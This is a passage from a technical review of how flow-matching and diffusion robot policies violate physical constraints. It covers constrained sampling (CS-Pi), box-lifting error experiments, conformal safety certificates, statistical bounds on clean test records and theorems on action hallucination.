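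If the rule demands exactly 200 mm with no tolerance, a policy with a density will satisfy it with probability zero. Let $s$ be the separation between the grippers, and suppose that its density never exceeds some number $M$. Then

$$P\big(|s - 200| \le \varepsilon\big) \le 2M\varepsilon$$

and the right-hand side goes to zero as $\varepsilon$ does. Upreti and Belle state the same result for any set of independent smooth equations, and add that no penalty in the training loss can change it. A flow-matching policy normally does have a density, because it starts from Gaussian noise and moves it along a smooth, reversible flow. The escape is to stop treating the constrained quantity as a free output, for example by computing one gripper's position from the other's.

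It may also be difficult to learn a thin constraint through ordinary training, even approximately. Upreti and Belle divide the spread of the raw quantities by the spread of the gap between them. For two grippers that move across a half-metre range while their separation varies by half a millimetre, this ratio would be about 1,000. At high ratios, Upreti and Belle's unconstrained generators could reproduce each quantity's distribution and still violate the constraint on a constant fraction of samples. Those generators were adversarial networks trained on tabular data, so the effect may differ in size for robot policies.

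### How CS-Pi combines plausibility with a constraint

CS-Pi, the sampler by Bhattacharya and colleagues that takes a new constraint at deployment, aims at the restricted distribution $q_C$ without retraining the policy. Rejection sampling is too slow when permitted chunks are rare. Projection, which replaces a chunk with the nearest permitted one, is fast but may return something that the policy would never have produced. CS-Pi uses the projected chunk as a starting point for another sample:

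1. Draw a chunk $\hat a$ from the policy.
2. Find the nearest permitted chunk $a_c$ and its distance $\delta$ from $\hat a$. If $\delta$ is within a small tolerance, execute $\hat a$.
3. Otherwise, mix $a_c$ with fresh Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ to get $a_n = n\,a_c + (1-n)\,\epsilon$, where $n = k/(k+\delta)$.
4. Run the unmodified policy from time $n$ to time 1 to get a new $\hat a$, and go back to step 2.

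The constant $k$ controls how much noise the method adds after a correction of a given size. With $k = 10$, a chunk that had to move a distance of 10 restarts from the halfway point, $n = 0.5$, where the policy may still switch to another route. A chunk that had to move only 0.1 restarts at $n = 0.99$ and changes very little. As $k$ approaches zero, the method becomes rejection sampling, and as $k$ approaches infinity, it becomes projection. If no draw passes within a fixed number of rounds, usually five, CS-Pi can project the last draw and execute the result.

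Bhattacharya and colleagues tested switching between routes on a toy problem with a known answer. They trained a policy on two equally likely clusters of points and blocked one cluster. Of 500 draws, 241 landed in the blocked cluster. CS-Pi moved 85.9% of these to the open cluster, compared with 92.5% for exact rejection sampling. Projection moved none there and left each point near the edge of the blocked region, where the policy's density was much lower. All three methods satisfied the constraint on every draw, so comparing violation rates would have shown no difference between them.

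### CS-Pi's results

The main experiments measure "safe success", the percentage of runs that complete the task without a collision. Gradient guidance and Trust Sampling adjust the sampling steps to reduce a collision penalty, while SafeDiffuser and SafeFlowMatcher use control barrier functions.

| Method | 2D navigation | Shelf | Real robot | 10 spheres | 16 spheres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained policy | 5.2 | 3.3 | 10 | 8.9 | 0.8 |
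| Gradient guidance | 67.2 | 32.0 | 25 | 23.6 | 4.7 |
| Trust Sampling | 34.9 | 53.3 | 20 | 77.0 | 38.7 |
| Rejection sampling | 79.4 | 34.7 | not tested | 56.7 | 14.1 |
| Projection | 99.8 | 55.3 | 40 | 88.2 | 62.1 |
| SafeDiffuser | 100.0 | 13.3 | not tested | 36.4 | 7.4 |
| SafeFlowMatcher | 45.2 | 44.7 | not tested | 61.8 | 21.9 |
| CS-Pi | 99.0 | 81.3 | 55 | 99.9 | 91.8 |

The navigation, shelf and real-robot tests included obstacles that were absent from training. The unconstrained policy's low scores on these tests show that plausible actions can break a new rule, but they don't show that the policy learned its training data badly.

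The navigation task, in which a point crosses a square, clearly separates how likely an action is from whether it is permitted. Each method had 200 runs in each of six arrangements of obstacles. The unconstrained policy's chunks had a mean log-likelihood of 1.66 nats per dimension, but its safe success rate was only 5.2%. Projection raised safe success to 99.8%, but its log-likelihood fell to −85.89. CS-Pi reached 99.0% with a log-likelihood of 1.53. A few extreme chunks can dominate a mean like projection's, and the methods differed less in the share of runs that stayed entirely within the region covered by the demonstrations, which was 64% for projection, 80% for the unconstrained policy and 86% for CS-Pi. SafeDiffuser did about as well as CS-Pi on this task, with 100% safe success and 83% of runs inside the region. Rejection sampling used about 74,000 network evaluations per run, compared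 with 283 for CS-Pi, and still ran out of attempts in many cases.

On the shelf task, a simulated seven-joint arm takes a small cube from a shelf and puts it on a table. Gradient guidance had the fewest collisions, colliding in 0.7% of 150 runs, but it reached the goal in only 32% of runs because it pushed the arm away from the cube as well as the obstacles. CS-Pi collided in 3.3% of runs and reached the goal in 84.7%. Its safe success rate of 81.3% may be slightly high by chance, since four further evaluations with the same $k$ averaged 75.8%. All four were still well above projection's 55.3%.

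On the shelf, CS-Pi's corrected actions were not typically more plausible than the unconstrained policy's samples. Their median log-likelihood was 9.68, compared with 10.00 for the unconstrained policy. CS-Pi's mean was higher, at 17.96 compared with 15.02, because of a minority of very high scores.

In the hardware test, a Franka arm running $\pi_{0.5}$, an existing vision-language-action model, had to pick up an apple and put it on a plate. Each method got ten trials in each of two layouts. CS-Pi succeeded safely in 11 of its 20 trials, projection in 8 and the unconstrained policy in 2. The gap between CS-Pi and projection could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, $p \approx 0.53$), but the gap between CS-Pi and the unconstrained policy probably is not ($p \approx 0.006$).

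The hardware logs also show how much "safe by construction" depends on the solver. The final projection guarantees a permitted chunk if one exists and the solver finds the nearest one exactly. CS-Pi resorted to this step for 4.8% of chunks, in 15 of the 20 trials. After the projection, half of those chunks still overlapped an obstacle by 9.7 mm or more. Controller lag also made the arm stop about 50 mm short of its commanded positions, so it could touch an obstacle even when the planned motion was clear.

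CS-Pi can also handle a preference that has no sharp boundary, by replacing the projection with a step that lowers a cost function. In 90 simulated runs, an arm had to reach a target with its gripper pointing down. CS-Pi achieved both in 65.6% of runs, compared with 6.7% for the best setting of gradient guidance. However, its joint motion was much rougher, with peak accelerations about 14 times those of the unconstrained policy. In the navigation task, CS-Pi both avoided obstacles and kept to a preferred height in every sample at three of six settings of $k$, while neither guidance method did so at any setting.

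### The stated limits, and the sphere test

Bhattacharya and colleagues acknowledge that their theory describes a single round of the loop and assumes that re-running the policy samples exactly from the right conditional distribution. They don't prove that the loop converges, and it stalled in the hardest navigation scene. The method needs a workable way to find the nearest permitted chunk and an accurate $C$, which the hardware system estimated from a camera once per run, assuming that nothing in the scene would move. If the policy gives almost no probability to permitted chunks, no sampler can return one that is both permitted and plausible. Because CS-Pi checks one chunk at a time, it can commit to a chunk that is safe in itself but has no safe continuation.

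The sphere test is the most relevant to premise 1 because the policy's training data included demonstrations from both of the test's obstacle layouts. A simulated arm has to move between two configurations without touching any spheres, with 10 in one layout and 16 in the other. Without correction, the policy succeeded safely in only 8.9% of runs with 10 spheres and 0.8% with 16. These rates cover only tasks that had a safe goal configuration, so impossible goals don't explain the low rates.

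If the demonstrators never hit a sphere and nearly all the failures were collisions, the divergence bound implies that the policy's average divergence from the demonstrations was at least roughly $-\log 0.089 \approx 2.4$ nats in the easier layout and 4.8 nats in the harder one. Using the bound to guarantee a collision rate of at most 2% would require a divergence of no more than about 0.02 nats. Training on the same obstacles did not teach the policy to avoid them reliably, but the test doesn't show whether the cause was too little data, too small a network, or start and goal positions unlike those in its demonstrations.

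## How closely trained policies keep to the constraints in their data

The box-lifting experiment by Foland and colleagues addresses two of the explanations that the sphere test left open. It varies the amount of data, and it largely rules out unfamiliar starting positions because the test runs began from a narrower range of box positions than the demonstrations covered. The best demonstrations satisfied the constraint almost perfectly, but the policies still missed it by more than a centimetre on average.

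### Two arms and a box

An operator with a virtual-reality headset steered two simulated arms through hand controllers. Once the grippers were around the box, the operator locked their relative pose and steered only one arm. Software computed joint angles for the other arm that kept the relative pose fixed, and held that arm still when no such angles existed. The operator recorded 200 demonstrations this way, including short recoveries from mistakes that an early policy had made.

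To get worse data, Foland and colleagues regenerated the demonstrations with a drifting error $Z_t$ added to the gripper commands:

$$\mathrm{d}Z_t = -\alpha Z_t\,\mathrm{d}t + \eta\,\mathrm{d}W_t$$

The first term pulls the error weakly back towards zero, and the second adds random pushes of size $\eta$. An error at one moment therefore carries over to the next, as with an unsteady hand. Four values of $\eta$, starting at zero, gave datasets with average position errors of 0, 0.40, 1.01 and 2.02 cm. At the highest noise level, the demonstrations only just completed the task. The team trained 16 policies, one for each combination of noise level and dataset size, and ran each 200 times.

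They measured the error in the policy's predicted actions, before the controller and the grippers could mask it. For each chunk predicted during the lift, they compared the relative pose of the grippers with the pose in the latest observation. This comparison is fair to the policy, which receives only two observations at a time and so has no record of how it first grasped the box. But it misses slow drift. If the grippers slip by 2 mm during every chunk, each new measurement starts from the slipped position.

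The average position errors, in centimetres, were:

| Error in the demonstrations | 50 demos | 100 demos | 150 demos | 200 demos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.38 | 1.32 | 1.24 | 1.22 |
| 0.40 | 1.44 | 1.35 | 1.28 | 1.22 |
| 1.01 | 1.61 | 1.36 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| 2.02 | 1.74 | 1.48 | 1.44 | 1.30 |

Trained on 200 clean demonstrations, the policy was off by an average of 1.22 cm and 1.80°. The standard deviation of the position error was 0.58 cm, so by the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, at least 60% of the predictions were more than 5 mm off. With a 5 mm tolerance, most of the policy's output would therefore violate the constraint, although the data contained no violations.

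Quadrupling the number of clean demonstrations from 50 to 200 lowered the error by only 12%. If every further quadrupling did the same, reaching 1 mm would take about 20 more, or hundreds of trillions of demonstrations. A curve through four points can't be reliably extrapolated that far, but collecting more of the same data does look like a poor way to reach a tight tolerance.

Noise in the data mattered less as the dataset grew. Training on the noisiest demonstrations raised the error by 26% when there were 50 of them and by 6.6% when there were 200. Foland and colleagues conjecture that a policy with enough data averages out errors that scatter around zero. A constant error, such as one from a badly calibrated gripper, would not average out.

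Task success, by contrast, depended more on the quality of the data than on the quantity. The policy trained on 50 clean demonstrations fully succeeded more often than the one trained on 200 of the noisiest. The mildest noise did not reduce success and may have increased it, perhaps because slightly varied data prepare a policy for the states it drifts into.

The experiment found no sign that a strongly curved constraint surface is harder to learn than a nearly flat one. The team measured curvature with the Kretschmann scalar, a sum of squares in which positive and negative curvature cannot cancel. Its correlation with the constraint error averaged −0.098 over the 16 policies and was never stronger than −0.165. Curvature also did not help predict whether a run would succeed. The runs may have covered too little of the surface for its curvature to matter, or the shape of the demonstrated data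 may matter more than the shape of the constraint.

### Why the success rate hid the violations

Foland and colleagues repeated the task on real arms with a policy trained on 100 demonstrations. The policy put the box on the shelf in 73% of runs, with average errors of 0.81 cm and 1.04°. In 19% of runs the arms never picked the box up. The slim, light box toppled easily as the arms pushed it into position. Only 8% of runs ended with a dropped box, usually after a poor grasp.

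So a policy that broke the constraint by most of a centimetre rarely dropped anything. The grippers were compliant, meaning they gave way a little under load, and held the box firmly enough to absorb the mismatch between the two arms. The success rate also included the 13% of runs in which one gripper lost its hold on the way.

If the arms and grippers together act like a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, a disagreement of 1.2 cm still presses on the box with 12 newtons, roughly the weight of a full one-litre bottle. With a setup ten times as stiff, the force is 120 newtons. A cardboard box may survive that, but a glass tank probably won't. The paper warns that such a policy could exert damaging forces that its success measure does not capture. This is a reason to be wary when a study's only evidence that a policy has learned a constraint is task success.

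### Known surfaces and a known interval

A grasp differs from run to run, and so does the surface it defines. Rogel Garcia, Kyaw and Kelly (2026), in *Exploring the Intrinsic Geometry of Diffusion Models with Constrained Inverse Kinematics*, used surfaces they could calculate in advance. For each of two robot arms, they trained one diffusion model on joint angles that satisfied seven kinds of constraint. The loosest kept the hand on a plane, and the tightest fixed its full position and orientation.

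They first checked whether the model had learned the right number of free directions. They slightly perturbed a valid set of joint angles many times and recorded the direction of the model's score each time. At low noise, the score points straight back to the surface of valid joint angles, so the number of independent directions recorded equals the number of constraints, and the remaining directions are free. The estimated dimension matched the true one for every constraint on both arms, after an adjustment for the one case in which the valid solutions are isolated points.

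They then took pairs of valid solutions, ran the sampler backwards to make them partly noisy, mixed each pair in various proportions and denoised the mixtures. On average, the resulting joint angles missed the position constraint by anywhere from less than a millimetre to a few millimetres, depending on the constraint. That is much closer than the box-lifting policies came, but this test was easier. The model received the constraint and the target as numbers, with no camera images to interpret, and each mixture began from two valid solutions. Even so, a model that had correctly learned the dimension of the surface could still produce points off it.

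A surface is hard to hit because it has no volume, but a trained model can also miss a much easier target, one with plenty of room inside. *Diffusion-based Planning with Learned Viability Filters* (Ioannidis, Reda and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. It draws numbers uniformly between −2 and 2, counts those in the interval $[-1, 1]$ as successes, and trains a diffusion model on the successes alone. Most of the model's samples land in the interval, but some fall below −1 or above 1, even though every training example obeys the rule.

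The model violates the constraint at the edges, where the training density drops abruptly to zero but the model's density falls off more gradually. The data also lack the safety margin that the Wasserstein bound relied on, since there are as many examples just below 1 as around 0.

Noise makes the leak worse because it corrupts the labels. If a random disturbance with a standard deviation of 0.2 shifts each number before anyone checks it, a number at 1.1 has a 31% chance of counting as a success, and about 8% of recorded "successes" lie outside the interval. A model that fitted these data perfectly would break the rule about 8% of the time. The same thing could happen in a robotics lab if the team selected safe demonstrations using a sensor whose readings of the distance between the cup and the glass were off by a few millimetres.

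### Manifold adherence

Pan and colleagues also studied how closely policies keep to their data, but their aim was to explain task success. They compared flow policies with regression policies, which output a single action directly, on 28 benchmarks. With the same network architectures, the two performed about equally well on most tasks. Flow policies did better mainly on tasks that need high precision, such as Tool-Hang, a simulated task with a tight insertion.

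Validation loss, the average error on expert data held back from training, is the usual measure of how accurately a policy predicts the expert's actions, and it did not account for the difference between the flow and regression policies. With one transformer network on Tool-Hang, the flow policy's success rate rose from 6% with one integration step to 68% with nine, while its validation loss only fell from 0.093 to 0.089. The regression policy had a lower loss than either, 0.084, but succeeded 18% of the time.

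Pan and colleagues found a better indicator in what they call *manifold adherence*, and they measure it as follows:

1. Push the simulated robot slightly off an expert trajectory by adding noise to the expert's action.
2. Let the policy predict an action $a$ from the resulting observation.
3. Find the $k$ training states nearest to the current one and collect the expert's actions there as the columns of a matrix $A$.
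4. Compute how far $a$ is from the nearest combination of those actions:

$$\min_c \|a - Ac\|_2$$

A small distance means high adherence. When the training data came from a deterministic expert, the average distance on Tool-Hang was 0.067 for regression and 0.042 for flow.

The team also built a policy with only two steps. It makes a first guess at the action, multiplies the guess by 0.9, and feeds it back into the same network for a correction. During training, the second step receives a noisy version of the expert's action, so the network learns to correct imperfect guesses. This policy is not trained to model a distribution, yet it also showed high adherence. With a U-Net, another common architecture, it succeeded in 74% of Tool-Hang runs, compared with 66% for flow with nine steps and 46% for regression. A similar two-step policy trained without the noise succeeded in 33%.

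Adherence can improve while validation loss stays the same because they measure different errors. Validation loss measures errors in any direction at states the expert visited, whereas adherence is measured at states just off the expert's path and leaves out errors along directions in which nearby expert actions vary. Suppose a robot is pushing a peg into a hole, and the demonstrations differ in how fast the peg goes in but not in how it lines up. If one policy pushes 1 mm too far along the hole's axis and another pushes 1 mm sideways, their validation losses are equal, but only the sideways error lowers adherence and jams the peg. Pan and colleagues conjecture that this is why adherence correlates with success on precise tasks. They don't know why flow policies adhere better than regression policies. Existing theory explains why generative models learn to project onto a manifold, but a well-trained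 regression model should learn that too, and the team's analysis of a simplified linear model did not explain the difference.

Adherence measures how plausible an action is when the observation is unfamiliar, not whether the action complies with a rule. The formula contains no constraint, and it gives a perfect score, a distance of zero, to any weighted combination of nearby expert actions. An action ten times as large as a demonstrated one therefore scores perfectly, and so does the average route through the wine glass when nearby demonstrations pass it on both sides. The measure's designers acknowledge that it only roughly approximates the set of good actions. A policy that blended the actions of its five nearest neighbours succeeded in at most 12% of Tool-Hang runs.

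An action can be typical of the training data and still belong to a different situation from the current one. *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies* proposes that a diffusion policy trained on few demonstrations works much like a lookup table, finding the most similar training image and replaying the action stored with it. Its evidence includes tests in which policies still recalled training actions when shown images very unlike the training data. The nearest-neighbour policy did poorly on Tool-Hang, however, which suggests that lookup does not fully explain how diffusion policies perform precise tasks.

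*Manifold-Stable Flow Matching* (2026) adds a prescribed pull to the sampler that draws actions towards a manifold. On one task, the manifold is the set of valid rotations, which has a known formula, and the method greatly reduced deviations from it. On another, Push-T, the method has to estimate the manifold from demonstrations, so a stronger pull only makes the actions more like the demonstrations.

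### Training against violations

If imitation alone leaves violations, the next idea is to train the policy against them directly. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, do this after ordinary training has finished. They write cost functions $c_k(s,a)$ for hazards such as poking an object with the gripper or approaching it out of alignment. Starting from the original policy $\mu$, they aim for a new policy

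$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \mu(a \mid s)\,\exp\Big(-\sum_k \lambda_k c_k(s,a)\Big)$$

where the weights $\lambda_k$ set how strongly each cost counts. The policy generates its own practice runs, and training moves its denoising directions towards lower cost. The cost functions need the positions of the objects, but only during training. Afterwards the policy runs on its normal observations, with no safety check attached.

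The method improved four policies on seven simulated two-arm tasks. A run is "safe" here if it satisfies every safety condition from start to finish.

| Policy | Success before | Success after | Safe before | Safe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 45% | 73% | 41% | 65% |
| 3D Diffusion Policy | 27% | 43% | 32% | 41% |
| RDT-1B | 56% | 79% | 36% | 62% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 56% | 81% | 37% | 62% |

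Safety and success rose together, probably because a misplaced grip that counts as a violation often spoils the task too. The average safe rate also rose substantially on four real tasks, including fitting a heat sink to a graphics card. These gains are large for a policy that needs no extra machinery when it runs, but even the best of the four policies still had a violation in more than a third of its simulated runs. For Diffusion Policy, the safe rate after training ranged from 21% on the hardest task to 89% on the easiest.

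Even a perfectly trained policy can violate the constraints, because the exponential factor in the formula is never zero for a finite cost, so $\pi^*$ can produce any action that $\mu$ can. An action with a weighted cost of 5 becomes about 150 times less likely relative to a harmless one. Raising the weights would shrink the factor further, but Wu and colleagues found that large weights pushed the policy into unfamiliar states where it could no longer do the task. They therefore strengthen the constraints gradually, and they advise treating the method as "a risk-reduction mechanism rather than a formal safety guarantee".

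### What a clean test record proves

A better-trained policy might get through a whole test without a violation. How much that proves depends on the number of runs. If the true violation rate is $v$ and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no violation in $n$ runs is $(1-v)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-v)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad v = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

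This approximation, known as the rule of three, works well for large $n$. After 200 clean runs, the number each box-lifting policy had, the bound is 1.5%. After 20 clean runs, the number in CS-Pi's apple-and-plate test, it is 14%. A robot with a violation rate of 1.5% would still pass a 200-run test about one time in 20. If it did the task 100 times a day, it would break the rule more than once a day on average.

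Bounding the violation rate at one per million runs takes about three million runs without a violation, or nearly six years of continuous testing at one minute per run. In a test of 200 runs, a single violation raises the bound from 1.5% to about 2.4%.

The runs have to be independent and typical of later use. Chunks from the same run share a scene and a grasp, so 200 runs of 50 chunks each are not 10,000 independent trials. If the engineers try ten versions of a policy and keep the one with the fewest violations, its low count is partly luck, and they need new runs to test that version. 200 runs at the same table with the same glass give no bound for a different table.

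### Conformal certificates

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns recorded errors into a safety margin with a stated probability. *Certify, Then Select* (Moroncelli and Roveda, 2026) applies it to diffusion policies that meet a new hazard, such as a moving obstacle. The method draws several chunks of actions from the policy and checks each one against a forecast of the hazard's motion. A chunk passes if the robot is predicted to stay clear of the hazard, with a margin for forecast errors, both during the chunk and while braking afterwards. The robot then executes the passing chunk that a separate network rates as most promising for the task.

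To set the margin, they record $n$ episodes of the hazard moving and note the largest forecast error in each, scaled by how uncertain the forecast was expected to be. They sort these errors from smallest to largest and, for a chosen failure probability $\varepsilon$, take the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon)\rceil$. With 99 episodes and $\varepsilon = 5\%$, this is the 95th smallest. If a new episode is of the same kind as the recorded ones, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with theirs, so it exceeds the 95th smallest recorded error with a probability of at most 5%.

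The theorem then bounds the chance of any violation during an episode:

$$P(\text{violation}) \le \varepsilon + P(\mathcal{B})$$

Here $\mathcal{B}$ is the event that the robot strays too far from its predicted motion. Calibration covers the hazard's motion but not the robot's, so $P(\mathcal{B})$ is unknown unless someone obtains a value separately. The bound also averages over possible sets of recordings. With 99 episodes and a target of 5%, about one set in 20 would leave a true exceedance rate of 9% or more.

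In simulated tests, a robot arm had to move a can under five constraints absent from training, with 200 episodes for each. Under the worst constraint for each method, the unmodified policy violated the constraint in 73.5% of episodes and the certified method in 0.5%, or one episode in 200. For the certified method's worst constraint, the test alone therefore supports an upper bound of about 2.4% on the violation rate.

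The guarantee requires *exchangeability*, meaning the recorded episodes and the new one would be equally probable in any order. Independent episodes from the same unchanging source satisfy this. Suppose the team records people walking past the robot during the day, but people on the night shift tend to run. The night episodes then come from a different distribution, and the 5% figure no longer holds. The theorem also assumes that the hazard's motion does not depend on the robot, which is false if a person steps back when the arm approaches.

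Moroncelli and Roveda need the second assumption because it lets one calibration work for any controller. Calibrating on the robot's own runs is harder. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) points out that a new safety margin changes how the controller acts, which changes the states the robot visits and the errors it encounters there. A margin calibrated on the old controller's runs may therefore be wrong for the new one.

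The event the percentage refers to also matters. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), a diffusion policy handles an open bottle, and a learned model of the world predicts whether each chunk will cause a spill. If a chunk would cause a spill, conformal calibration limits the probability of accepting it to $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 5\%$ and independent errors, a policy that proposes ten such chunks in a run could still have a 40% chance of getting at least one accepted. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calibrates a failure detector on successful runs only, so its bound limits how often a successful run triggers a false alarm, but not how often the detector misses a failure.

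## Why a continuous generator produces some invalid actions

More data and better training lowered the error rates in these experiments but never removed the errors. Soh and Lim (2026), in *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, prove that in some situations no amount of either can remove them. The cause is a mismatch between the shape of the valid set and the kind of function that turns noise into actions. One of their theorems concerns valid sets that come in separate pieces, and another concerns valid sets that are very thin. (They also derive a limit on long runs.)

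### The hallucination rate

The theory starts from a *validity oracle*, a function $f(s,a)$ that equals 1 if taking action $a$ in state $s$ respects the physical and environmental constraints, and 0 if it doesn't. For a chunk, the constraints must hold at every intermediate state, so a chunk that sweeps through a glass and ends somewhere harmless still scores 0. The oracle is only a definition, so nobody needs to be able to compute it.

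An *action hallucination* is an action that scores 0. The *hallucination rate* in state $s$ is the probability of generating one:

$$H(s) = \Pr_Z\big[f(s, \pi(s,Z)) = 0\big]$$

Here $\pi(s,z)$ is the chunk that the policy generates from the noise $z$ in state $s$. The hallucination rate is the violation rate of one chunk in one state, with physical validity as the constraint. The proofs depend only on the shape of the valid set, so they also apply to a written rule such as the 5 cm rule if its permitted set has the same shape.

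Soh and Lim assume that the policy knows everything about the state that is relevant to the task, so no glass is ever hidden behind the cup. This assumption favours the policy and means the invalid actions in the theorems come from the generator alone. A real robot also has to cope with bad camera images and misjudged positions.

### Two routes with a gap between them

Suppose a low shelf prevents the arm from lifting the cup over the wine glass. Count a chunk as valid only if it carries the cup past the glass without touching it. The valid chunks then form two separate regions, one for each side of the glass. If the policy can generate chunks from both regions, it must also generate invalid ones:

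1. Pick some noise $z_L$ that produces a left-hand chunk and some noise $z_R$ that produces a right-hand chunk.
2. Draw a straight line from $z_L$ to $z_R$. Every point on the line is a possible noise sample, because Gaussian noise covers the whole space.
3. Move along the line and watch the chunk that each point produces. If the policy is continuous in the noise, the chunk changes gradually, without jumps.
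4. The chunk starts in the left region and ends in the right one. No unbroken series of valid chunks connects the two, so some point on the line produces an invalid chunk.
5. A chunk that clearly hits the glass still hits it after a small enough change. A small ball of noise around that point therefore produces only invalid chunks, and a Gaussian gives every ball a positive probability.

So $H(s) > 0$. The proof never mentions the training data, which could consist of a billion perfect demonstrations.

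The proof requires the policy to be continuous in the noise. Flow matching normally satisfies this, since a small change in the starting noise leads to a small change in the endpoint. Some diffusion samplers add fresh noise at every step, but the proof still works if $z$ stands for all of these draws together.

The assumption that a real gap separates the valid actions is easier to break. If a chunk only has to avoid the glass, the arm can stop short of it. The generator can then move from the left-hand route to the right-hand one by shortening the first until the arm barely moves and then lengthening the second. Every chunk along the way is valid, so the proof no longer implies a collision. Soh and Lim accept that the valid set is often connected for small single commands. They reply that the set of actions that make *progress* towards the goal can still be disconnected, and that sets of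 longer chunks tend to split into more pieces. For such tasks, the failure the theorem predicts may be a stalled arm rather than a broken glass. The gap is more clearly physical when, for example, an arm can reach the same hand position with its elbow in either of two places and the joint limits rule out everything in between.

### How often the policy lands in the gap

A positive probability could still be negligible, so Soh and Lim add assumptions to bound it from below. They assume that the policy is *$L$-Lipschitz* in the noise, so changing the noise by a distance $r$ changes the action by at most $Lr$. They also assume that the $M$ valid regions are at least $2W$ apart, with a forbidden buffer of width $W$ around each one.

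Now look at the noise that produces region $i$, and let $p_i$ be its probability. Any other noise within a distance $W/L$ of it moves the action by less than $W$, so the action lands in the forbidden buffer. Each region's noise therefore has a halo of invalid noise around it, and the halos don't overlap. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives the smallest probability that a halo can have. Adding the halos up gives

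$$H(s) \ge \sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big[\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_i) + W/L\big) - p_i\Big]$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$.

With two equally likely regions, $p_1 = p_2 = p$ and $H = 1 - 2p$. Substituting this into the bound gives $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) + W/L) \le \tfrac12$, so $p \le \Phi(-W/L)$ and

$$H(s) \ge 2\,\Phi(W/L) - 1$$

The minimum rate is about 8% for $W/L = 0.1$ and 0.8% for $W/L = 0.01$. This bound cannot be improved in general, because a simple policy attains it. Let the action be a single number $x = Lz$, the sideways distance at which the cup passes the centre of the glass. If every $x$ between $-W$ and $W$ is forbidden, the policy fails exactly when $z$ lies between $-W/L$ and $W/L$.

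If $W$ is 5 cm, an 8% failure rate corresponds to a policy that moves the cup 50 cm per unit of noise. A failure rate of one in a million requires a slope of about 40 kilometres per unit. The map needs to be that steep only in the narrow band of noise where it switches sides, but a network still has to learn something very close to a jump.

The minimum rate of invalid actions rises with the number of regions. With 16 equally likely regions and $W/L = 0.1$, the same calculation gives a minimum of about 18%. The minimum is lower when the policy chooses some regions more often than others. If the policy takes one of two routes only 1% of the time, the isoperimetric inequality gives a minimum of only about 0.7%.

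These figures assume a single $L$ for all possible noise. The full theorem requires $L$ to hold only within some radius $R$, and it subtracts the probability that the noise falls outside. In two dimensions, a radius of 3 excludes 1.1% of the noise, so a bound of 0.8% would fall below zero. Noise for a chunk of 448 numbers typically has a length of about 21, so the radius must be larger than that for the theorem to give a bound above zero.

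### Tests of the trade-off

Soh and Lim trained small flow-matching and diffusion models on valid two-dimensional actions from separate horizontal strips. The models still produced actions in the gaps between the strips, and the rate of invalid actions rose roughly in line with both the number of strips and the ratio of $W$ to the estimated $L$.

Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, derive a similar trade-off. Let $B$ be the probability of an action outside every valid region, $\Delta$ the smallest distance between regions, and $N$ the number of regions that each get a probability above $\tau$. Then

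$$B \;\ge\; \frac{(N-1)\,\Delta}{2L}\;\varphi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\tau)\big)$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. They tested it on four navigation tasks in which a policy sees one image and then outputs a complete path of 60 steps. They estimated the policy's steepness from how fast its output changed between one route and another. They also measured how much of the noise between routes led to invalid paths. The results for a flow-matching policy were:

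| Task | Routes | Steepness divided by $\Delta$ | Invalid share between routes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 | 7.9 | negligible | 100% |
| Sequential | 4 | 17.7 | negligible | 99% |
| Radial | 16 | 2.63 | 46% | 47% |
| Corridor | 16 | 1.67 | 55% | 41% |

The two policies with gentle slopes failed more than half the time, as the theory suggests. But their tasks also had at least four times as many routes as the other tasks, so we can't separate the effect of steepness from that of difficulty with only four results. Geometry may also account for only part of the failures. With $\tau$ = 1%, the threshold Datres and colleagues use, putting the measured slopes into the formula gives minimum failure rates of roughly 8% for Radial and 11% for Corridor, whereas the actual rates were 53% and 59%.

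There is also older evidence that diffusion models fit separate regions well. In *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022) proved that a network that turns Gaussian noise into data needs a large Lipschitz constant to fit well-separated modes. They found in experiments that diffusion models did not have this limitation. This is consistent with the theorem because a sampler with many steps can be very steep overall even if each step is only moderately steep, and a steep enough sampler has a small minimum rate of invalid actions.

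However, engineers often prefer smooth networks. *Unveiling the Latent Space Geometry of Push-Forward Generative Models* (2022) lists common ways to limit the Lipschitz constant $L$, such as clipping a network's parameters or penalising its gradients. These techniques can make training more stable, but a policy with a small $L$ has to put more probability in the gap or omit some routes.

### Why thin sets need extreme density

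The second theorem applies even if the valid set is connected. Suppose the valid actions all lie within a tolerance $\delta$ of a smooth surface of dimension $k$ in a $d$-dimensional action space. They then lie in a tube that extends a distance $\delta$ from the surface in each of the $d-k$ perpendicular directions, so for small $\delta$ the tube's volume is at most $C\delta^{d-k}$ for some constant $C$. For a tube around a curve in three dimensions, $d-k=2$, so halving the radius cuts the volume to a quarter.

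As with the separation between two grippers, the probability of landing in the tube is at most its volume multiplied by the highest density inside it. If the policy is to keep its hallucination rate at or below $\eta$, then

$$\text{highest density in the tube} \;\ge\; \frac{1-\eta}{C}\;\delta^{-(d-k)}$$

The fixed grip on a box imposes six equality constraints, so $d-k=6$. To keep the same success rate with a tolerance ten times as tight, the policy needs a density a million times as high. If 90% of its samples are spread evenly through the tube of actions within tolerance, and the tolerance is halved while the density stays the same, the tube's volume shrinks by a factor of 64 and about 1.4% of the samples are still valid.

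Generating a valid chunk is harder still. If each of the 16 configurations in a chunk has to satisfy the six constraints, there are 96 constraints in total and the required density grows by a factor of $10^{96}$. This factor corresponds to only a tenfold reduction in spread in each of 96 directions.

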